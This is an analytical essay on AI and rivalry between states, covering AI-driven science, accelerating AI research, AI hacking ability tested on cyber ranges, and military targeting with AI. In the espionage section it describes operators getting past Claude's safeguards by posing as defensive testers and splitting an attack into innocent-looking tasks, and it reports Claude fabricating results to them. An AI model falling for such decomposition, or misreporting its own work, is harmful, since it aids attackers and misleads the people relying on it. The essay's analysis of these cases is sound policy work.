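Countries rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through many sectors, according to Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, as summarised for the International Monetary Fund in *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz 2024). Ding, who co-wrote the strategic assets test, disagrees with the theory that countries rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits before anyone can catch up.

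In the late 19th century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to its success in spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across industries, which it did partly by training large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. A century later, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States was better at getting computers into the rest of the economy.

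The spread of a technology can matter more than its invention. Suppose country A has a leading AI industry that makes up 2% of its economy and grows by 30% in a year, which adds 0.6% to national output. Country B has no AI industry but uses A's models across 60% of its economy, which raises productivity there by 1.5% and adds 0.9% to national output. B has to pay A for the models, but it still gains more than A if they cost less than 0.3% of its output.

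China's AI Plus programme, which the State Council issued in August 2025, looks like an attempt to be country B while also building models. It covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Meeting them wouldn't show that anyone had produced more, because someone who asks a phone assistant about the weather raises the adoption rate without raising output.

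The American approach relies on private companies, which spend far more. Four of them planned to invest $650 billion in 2026. Much of that money pays for spreading AI as well as for competing to build better models, because the same data centres serve banks, shops and schools.

It is hard to say which country is ahead in adoption. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 28.3% of working-age Americans had used generative AI in the second half of 2025, which placed the United States 24th in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 64%, although it had no lab to match the leading American ones. China's official internet agency reported 515 million users by the middle of 2025, or 36.5% of the population. The American and Chinese figures aren't directly comparable, because Microsoft estimates use partly from its own products while the Chinese agency surveys people. But Microsoft's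 ranking shows that a country can build the best models without using AI the most.

Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. This goes against the common view that America is racing to build the best AI model while China focuses on using AI. If he is right, China's AI Plus initiative may be as much an attempt to fix a weakness as a sign of strength.

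Adoption also takes more than buying software. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to improve quickly but think the effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think the useful question is whether regulators can make testing faster without making it worse.

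If this is right, much of a country's gain from AI depends on institutions that rivals can't steal and may not be able to copy. A government can't import a well-run hospital system the way a foreign lab can imitate a model within months. This kind of national advantage doesn't directly harm rivals, and a country can improve its position by reforming its own institutions instead of restricting anyone else's technology.

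### A theorem and the system that found it

Scientific results spread more easily than ways of organising hospitals. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The problem is whether the equations that describe how fluids flow allow a smooth flow to develop infinite speeds. OpenAI proved that they do, at least under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work for one agent running continuously.

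No country can keep the benefit of a published theorem to itself. Anyone can read the proof, and a computer can check it, so a mathematician in Shanghai doesn't have to trust OpenAI. The theorem scores low on the other factors too, since engineers were already designing aircraft without it.

A rival can learn one theorem by reading the proof, but to find the next hundred it would need a comparable model and enough compute to run thousands of copies. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes how groundbreaking mathematical results came one after another once the company upgraded to a stronger model. The same model could presumably work on problems whose solutions OpenAI would prefer to sell or keep secret.

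OpenAI may not have kept the system to itself for long. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that the model was GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model built on the same base. If so, customers can now pay to use something close to it, though few could afford to run 10,000 agents.

The history of the proof suggests that ideas also spread before publication. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI began using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, knowledge passed by word of mouth between people around two American labs, the kind of local spillover that Krugman thought could bring countries into conflict. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own heavily AI-assisted proof, which needs no outside force.

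Most scientific results spread less freely than a theorem but more freely than a trade secret. For example, an AI system might find a better battery material, and the company that owns the system might patent it. Carmakers everywhere could then buy the battery, but the profits would go to the company, and the first factories might be near its engineers. The country with the system would get more of the benefit than its rivals, but much less than all of it.

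### The Genesis Mission

The US government is trying to build a national system for making discoveries. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, comparing it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order puts the Department of Energy in charge because the department runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The mission's stated aim is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

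The department is to connect the laboratories' computers to federal scientific data and train specialised models on that data. AI agents would then use these models to suggest hypotheses and plan experiments, some of which robots would carry out. The results would go back into the models. The order's priorities include biotechnology, nuclear energy, critical materials, semiconductors and quantum science.

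The data may be the hardest part for a rival to copy. Published papers mostly describe experiments that worked. A laboratory's own records also include raw measurements and failed attempts, which can help train a model to avoid approaches that don't work. The order calls for strict rules on who outside the government may use the data and models, including compliance with export controls. A Genesis discovery could therefore appear in an open journal while the data and models needed for further discoveries remain restricted.

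The order provided no new money. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments, about 0.05% of what the four big technology companies planned to spend in 2026. This figure understates the mission's resources, because the laboratories and many of their computers already exist. Twenty-four organisations signed agreements to take part that month, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. These companies sell to customers around the world, so what they learn from the mission may not stay in the United States.

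The main aim is also hard to check. AI makes papers and patents easier to produce in bulk, so counting them could mislead officials. A better measure would be the time from a research question to a working reactor part or approved drug, and Kapoor and colleagues' point about slow institutions applies here too.

### How a research lead could compound

Spillovers narrow a lead if rivals learn faster than the leader advances. Automated AI research might instead widen the lead. A lab with better models could use them to design still better ones, and its rate of progress would rise with each generation.

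This could matter even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one starting six months after the other. In the first scenario, the research ability of both labs' models doubles every 12 months. In the second, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before.

| Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage with steady doubling | Leader's advantage with faster and faster doubling |
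|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 36 | 1.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 48 | 1.4 times | 3.5 times |

Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinity after 60 months, so a shortage of chips or ideas would have to slow it before then. But a rival state might reasonably worry about month 48, so a stable lag of a few months, such as the one between open and closed models, is only limited reassurance.

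The best public evidence of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measures how badly its models predict unseen text from its own code, using a score called log-perplexity, or loss, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the groundbreaking mathematics began at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.76 means 2.1.

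Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores of 13 OpenAI models for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

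METR also studied Anthropic using the company's internal data. Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA* reports that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. The researchers subjectively estimate that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from using AI to develop AI. In informal surveys, employees estimated that they were working about 12 times faster, but METR considered that figure unreliable, which suggests that even at an AI company, employees' sense of their own productivity is weak evidence of how productive they are.

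Better algorithms seem to have improved AI more than bigger training runs have. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

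Doing 10^26 calculations takes surprisingly little compute. Britain's 21 exaFLOPS of public compute could do them in about eight weeks at full speed, or several months in practice, if the figures count calculations the same way. Britain lacks the know-how, and it lacks the compute for the many experiments that come before the final training run. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

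Because algorithms matter, a country's lead in AI is easier to lose and easier to hide than if it depended only on data centres. One engineer can explain a new training method in a conversation, which is much easier than moving a data centre abroad. Outsiders also can't see an unpublished algorithm the way satellites can photograph a data centre.

### The case for a slower path

Some of the evidence for compounding has simpler explanations. OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. Similarly, gw says OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research all at once. A backlog like that can produce a steep fall in loss only once.

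In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports Toby Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of how the company measured loss. Thezvi doubts this but notes that the test data are limited. Loss also doesn't capture the effects of training after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, yet IT之家 reports that they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capabilities index. So loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean capabilities are growing seven times faster.

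The Anthropic speed-up may also be less novel than it looks. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled that year, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI agents weren't yet good enough to explain that. Anthropic's pace doubled about a year later, so it may have got the same benefit late. This is a serious alternative to METR's 80% estimate. If it is right, Anthropic's progress should continue at the new speed rather than speed up again, as it would if the gains were compounding.

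Research also includes work that is hard to score. In a first test by Kapoor and colleagues, frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers they wrote. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that between June and October, the length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly than influential forecasts had predicted. But growth that falls short of a very fast forecast may still be fast, and a lab doesn't need to automate everything to pull ahead. AI research also involves a lot of work that is easy to score, such as making code run faster.

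Progress could also slow because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a technique that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. Better algorithms alone would then do less for a lab that couldn't get more chips. Davidson thinks this only slightly weakens the case for runaway progress.

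Such algorithms would still matter to states. If a lab published Davidson's hypothetical technique, everyone could read it, but a country with huge data centres would gain far more from it than one without. Publication could therefore widen a lead, whereas publishing a theorem narrows it.

### Signs that knowledge is becoming national

Leading labs are more guarded than they used to be about how their models work. Kaplan says labs rarely share data like the loss figures, and OpenAI hesitated to publish its own because such figures help competitors. Anthropic redacted most of what METR considered the most informative evidence in its study, including the breakdown of progress into compute, data and algorithms. By April 2025, Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on research papers it considered strategic, according to the Financial Times.

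Labs keep their methods secret mainly for commercial reasons, since Anthropic has as much reason to hide its methods from OpenAI as from DeepSeek. But this secrecy may also keep some knowledge within a country. When labs stop publishing, a larger share of the knowledge that still spreads does so through job changes and conversations, which mostly happen within a few American or Chinese cities. If American labs also wait longer to release finished models, ChinaTalk expects the delay to set back Chinese labs' access to new models they can learn from by about the same amount of time.

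Scientific models are becoming more closed too. DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, for anyone to use. It withheld the code when it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. After scientists protested, it released the model that November, but only for non-commercial use. This restriction protects commercial interests rather than national ones, since it applies equally to American and Chinese drug companies.

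Governments restrict access by nationality. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health stopped institutions in China and several other countries from using its controlled-access databases, which include genetic and health records. The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further and briefly barred all foreign nationals, wherever they worked. These measures are better evidence of strategic competition than company secrecy is, because a firm that cared only about profit would have no reason to turn away paying customers from friendly countries.

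Limits on foreign researchers can also send knowledge abroad. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American officials suspected him of communist sympathies and took away his security clearance in 1950. Five years later they let him leave for China, where he built up its missile programme.

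## When a model's hacking ability becomes a matter between states

Programmers fix bugs by working out what a program does, as opposed to what its author meant it to do. Attackers do the same to find flaws they can exploit. Suppose a program sets aside room for a hundred characters and never checks whether a user has typed more. A model that can fix this mistake must be able to spot the missing check, which is also what an attacker would look for. Software companies pay well for models that write and repair code, so developers competing for their business build models that can also help spies, even if no developer intends that.

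An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program do something forbidden. AI models became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them.

### A spying campaign run through Claude

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its programming assistant, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful. Ferra.ru's *Хакеры снова использовали ИИ-модель Claude для атак на компании и правительства* (2025), a Russian report, says that the attackers stole data from four victims and that China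 denies the accusation.

The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms doing defensive tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to use it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. The 80–90% figure measures effort, and people still made the important decisions, such as whom to attack and what to steal.

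Claude also fabricated results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. They mostly used free tools that security testers already use. The campaign is therefore good evidence that AI lets a few people do the work of many, but not that it gave a capable intelligence service a new kind of attack. Anthropic doesn't explain in its report how it identified the group as state-sponsored, and it also promotes Claude for defence against such attacks.

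A Chinese group was able to use a model made by Anthropic, an American company, by opening accounts and lying. A country's lead in models therefore doesn't guarantee it exclusive use of them. But Anthropic could also see what the group was doing, warn the victims and close the accounts. These are small versions of the panopticon and chokepoint effects that Farrell and Newman describe, exercised here by a company rather than a state.

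### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's model as general-purpose and "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". According to a summary by Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026), Anthropic attributes this ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not to explicit security training.

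The best-known comparison used flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 caused one crash, a less serious result.

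Project Glasswing, the limited release of this model, was meant to let selected organisations find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99% were still unpatched, according to the news aggregator daily.dev.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined whether Anthropic was exaggerating the model's hacking ability, as some sceptics thought. It combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

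The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a company that searches more will find more flaws even with an old model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

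These reports are compatible if earlier tools had already found most of the findable flaws in curl. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That could still matter a lot, because people have to spend time checking each suspected flaw.

### A British test that fell early

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, weak defences and a planted 32-step attack route, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was soon the second, and that AISI took this as a sign that the gains weren't limited to one company's models.

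AISI then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy has stronger security and no planted route. A model is told only to gain administrative control of a fictional company's research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run.

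| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn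 of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

So the test is strong evidence that a model can find its own way through a well-configured network once it is near the inside, but weak evidence about whether it can break in from the internet or avoid detection.

The pace of improvement probably matters more than any one test. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

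### A danger to everyone or an advantage for one state

Criminals who attack hospitals with AI endanger every country without giving any state an edge over its rivals. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, urges policymakers to treat Mythos as a national security risk, which they could do without believing they are in a rivalry with another state.

Hacking ability becomes rivalrous when one state has it first, fixes its own systems first, or can deny the ability to others. Invented figures for two countries show the difference. (They leave out whatever A learns by spying.)

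| What happens | A's annual loss | B's annual loss | A's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals get the ability and nobody is ready | $10 billion | $10 billion | 0 |
| A fixes its systems first | $4 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| A shares its fixes with B | $4 billion | $4 billion | 0 |
| A keeps the flaws secret and attacks B through them | $10 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

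In this example, A loses nothing by sharing the fixes, so a government that cared only about its own losses would have no reason to refuse. Keeping the flaws secret leaves A's hospitals and banks exposed, because they use the same software. Only a government that put a high value on weakening B would accept that risk.

Project Glasswing has some of both. The first group included Microsoft, Google and Apple, whose software is used all over the world, so a fix to Windows also protects a Chinese user who installs it. It also included JPMorgan Chase, but repairs to a bank's private systems help only the bank and its customers. All six early members named in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* are American. Meanwhile, German banks were consulting the authorities about the risks, so even close allies may have had less of a head start. The National Security Agency's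 reported access is harder to classify, because the agency could use such a model to protect American networks or to get into foreign ones.

China's government describes AI hacking ability as a threat both to China and to humanity. In October 2026 it proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates and modifies malicious code, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding flaws. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying that such technology could be used against China's defence industries and core government systems, and that in the hands of "non-state actors or malicious entities" it could threaten "the shared security of humanity".

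The draft fits the first concern better. An export ban doesn't stop anyone in China from using the technology, and tools for finding flaws are as useful to a foreign hospital's defenders as to its attackers. A government worried only about criminals would want other countries to have them for defense. Washington's restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 raise a similar question.

### How long a head start lasts

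The lead among American companies lasted only weeks, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April 2026. Closed models' lead over open-weight models is longer but has been shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight model available in June, the Chinese GLM-5.2, matched a four-month-old closed model on short tasks and a nearly seven-month-old one on long attacks. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. AISI describes the gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar abilities without the safeguards.

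Kimi K3's results show that the length of the gap depends on the measure. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated the model jointly with AISI in July. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, so the gap was very short by that measure. But the best American models completed 28.5 of the test's 32 steps on average, while Kimi K3 completed 17. In a separate test of exploitation, the best models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

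A one-in-ten success rate may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will succeed. Real attempts are less independent, because whatever stopped the first may stop the rest, and failures can alert the victim. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot later published the weights.

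Moonshot was more careful with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice environments but kept general coding. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%. The restricted model failed twice as often, but it kept about nine-tenths of the score and still beat its predecessor. This result is some of the best available evidence that hacking skill comes largely from general programming skill, although the filtering may have missed some material.

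Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Worry about criminals explains the decision better than rivalry with Americans does, because a Chinese company that cared only about beating Americans would have little reason to make its product worse at anything. Moonshot may also have wanted to please regulators, since it announced the decision about a week after Beijing proposed its export rules.

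The measure probably hinders criminals more than states. The company evidently built a less restricted version for comparison, so a model with stronger hacking ability exists in China, though the public can't download it. States can also add skills back through retraining. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that Russian hackers have been retraining open models for their intelligence needs. If filtering works against ordinary criminals but not against intelligence services, it reduces the danger states share but leaves most of their rivalry in place.

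### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers were combining software designed for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. AI had made familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC stressed that the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses.

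The size of the rise is hard to judge. In the year to August 2026, before the rise began, the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks, and 80 of the incidents were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Comparable figures for the following year will help measure it, although publicity about AI attacks could also make victims more willing to report them.

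These attacks look more like a shared danger than a contest over the most advanced models. A gang that gets in through a default password doesn't need the world's best model, and withholding Mythos from China wouldn't stop the gang. But the NCSC expects hostile states, especially China and Russia, to remain the greatest threat. They can use the same cheap tools, and a wave of ordinary crime makes it harder for defenders to notice attacks by states.

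### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Anthropic thinks attackers may benefit during the transition but defenders will benefit more in the long run. The short-run part is easy to believe, because an attacker may need only one good flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them. In April, 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had discovered were unpatched, which shows how much faster finding flaws can be than fixing them. Some old systems in power stations and hospitals are very hard to patch at all.

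The argument that defenders will have the advantage in the long run is that many of them can search their own code at once, before they release it. A repair also works against every attacker, and a program that doesn't change has a limited number of flaws. The curl result fits this argument, since a strong new model found almost nothing in code that people had already checked thoroughly. But most software does change, and AI is writing a great deal more of it. If new flaws appear as fast as defenders remove old ones, defenders may never gain that advantage.

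Much depends on how quickly defenders repair flaws during their head start. Suppose they know of 1,000 flaws and repair a fixed share of the remaining ones each month. Suppose also that attackers get an equally good model after either four or seven months, the ends of the range AISI measured for open-weight models.

| Share repaired each month | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
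|---|---|---|
| 20% | 410 | 210 |
| 40% | 130 | 28 |

Doubling the repair rate helps more here than delaying the attackers by another three months. A government could therefore gain more by helping its hospitals install updates than by trying to lengthen its lead over foreign labs. The NCSC now advises organisations to find and fix flaws within hours rather than days, and Britain has announced £70 million for a centre to find vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and economy.

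Evidence from the next few years could settle much of the dispute. Defenders are winning in the long run if each new model finds fewer serious flaws in programs that earlier models have already searched, but not if each finds another large batch. It also matters how the time between a flaw's discovery and the first attack that uses it compares with the time most users take to install the repair. AISI could help by testing an attacking model against a security team with an equally good one. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur describes AISI's announced plans for Zero Energy, which are to improve the network's isolation and to start some attacks outside it and others inside.

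Losses from hacking are evidence of a rivalry between states only if they differ by country. If losses fall in countries whose organisations had early access to the best models and keep rising elsewhere, early access gives a country a real relative advantage. If losses rise and fall together across countries, rival governments share the main problem.

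## What military use shows about the contest

Military use of AI can be evidence of a strategic competition because armed forces, unlike most AI customers, want an advantage over particular rivals. The evidence is stronger if they use frontier models, if a better model helps them beat an opponent, and if the state decides what the model may do. Military use alone is weaker evidence because armies also buy lorries and spreadsheets, and Ding and Dafoe's example of machine guns shows that soldiers may depend on a technology that doesn't need attention from a state's top leaders.

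### The Pentagon's plan

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, head of the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), sent its senior leaders an AI strategy. The memorandum describes military AI as a race and orders an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). Its seven leading projects include AI agents to help manage battles and GenAI.mil, a service meant to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading American models.

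Much of the memorandum could have come from a careful commercial customer. Officials must get new models into use within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon expects to fight partly with models any company can buy. They must also build systems whose components another supplier can replace, which keeps switching costs down and makes it harder for one firm to lock the Pentagon in. Hegseth plans to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars private companies are investing in AI.

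In other passages, Hegseth writes less like a commercial customer. He tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and says that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that don't reliably do what people intend. He also gives officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into all contracts for AI services, so that a supplier can't forbid anything the law allows.

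### Maven in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran seven weeks later, on 28 February. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, and the total reached 13,000 within a month. The software company Palantir builds Maven under a $1.3 billion contract. The system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals in one display, classifies possible targets and recommends weapons. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude, embedded in Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes.

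So at least one military has used a leading lab's model in a major war. It is harder to say how much the model contributed, because Maven does many things besides running Claude. Maven was also only roughly 60% accurate at identifying objects, according to Pentagon data reported by Military Times.

On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls range from about 150 to 180, including roughly 120 children. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

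Press accounts largely agree on the main error. The school was less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been inside its perimeter. An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool not linked to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

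AI's role is disputed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's inquiry found that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and the order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

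CNN's sources put more of the blame on people. They said the targeting platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. In May the head of US Central Command said the inquiry was nearly finished, but the Pentagon still hadn't released it as of 26 November.

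### What China's armed forces ask for

The CSET study *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to support targeting, find American ships and submarines, and predict unrest from news and social media. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The PLA may particularly want machines that help with decisions, because it doubts the judgement of its own officers.

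A request doesn't show that the requested technology worked or that soldiers use it. Most of the requests had small budgets, often with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for a major weapons system, though classified requests aren't in the data.

An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), provides firmer evidence of spending. It draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts awarded by the PLA. The 2,090 with published values total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. That total is less than half the value of Palantir's Maven contract, although it again excludes secret contracts. The number of awards between May and December rose by a fifth, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024. The organisations that won the most contracts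 were state-owned firms and defence research institutes, but nearly three-quarters of the organisations with at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership.

Chinese military units also want language models. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters saw a dozen military tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 export-controlled Nvidia H100 chips for research using a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes this request and argues that restricting Chinese labs' chips will eventually slow the military too, because the military uses the labs' models.

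That is plausible for training new models but less convincing for running existing ones, because 16 chips are easy to smuggle. The two models in the request were also much smaller than the labs' best. If the request is typical, the PLA's experiments so far depend more on cheap, adaptable models than on frontier ones.

### RAND's four competitions

Whether a better model helps an army win depends on the kind of fight. The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) covers quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against defence.

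ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* recounts the report's example for quantity and quality. One side has 300 superb robot jets and the other has 950 cheaper drones. Suppose each jet destroys enemies nine times as fast as a drone does. The report uses the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition that dates from the First World War:

fighting strength = quality × number²

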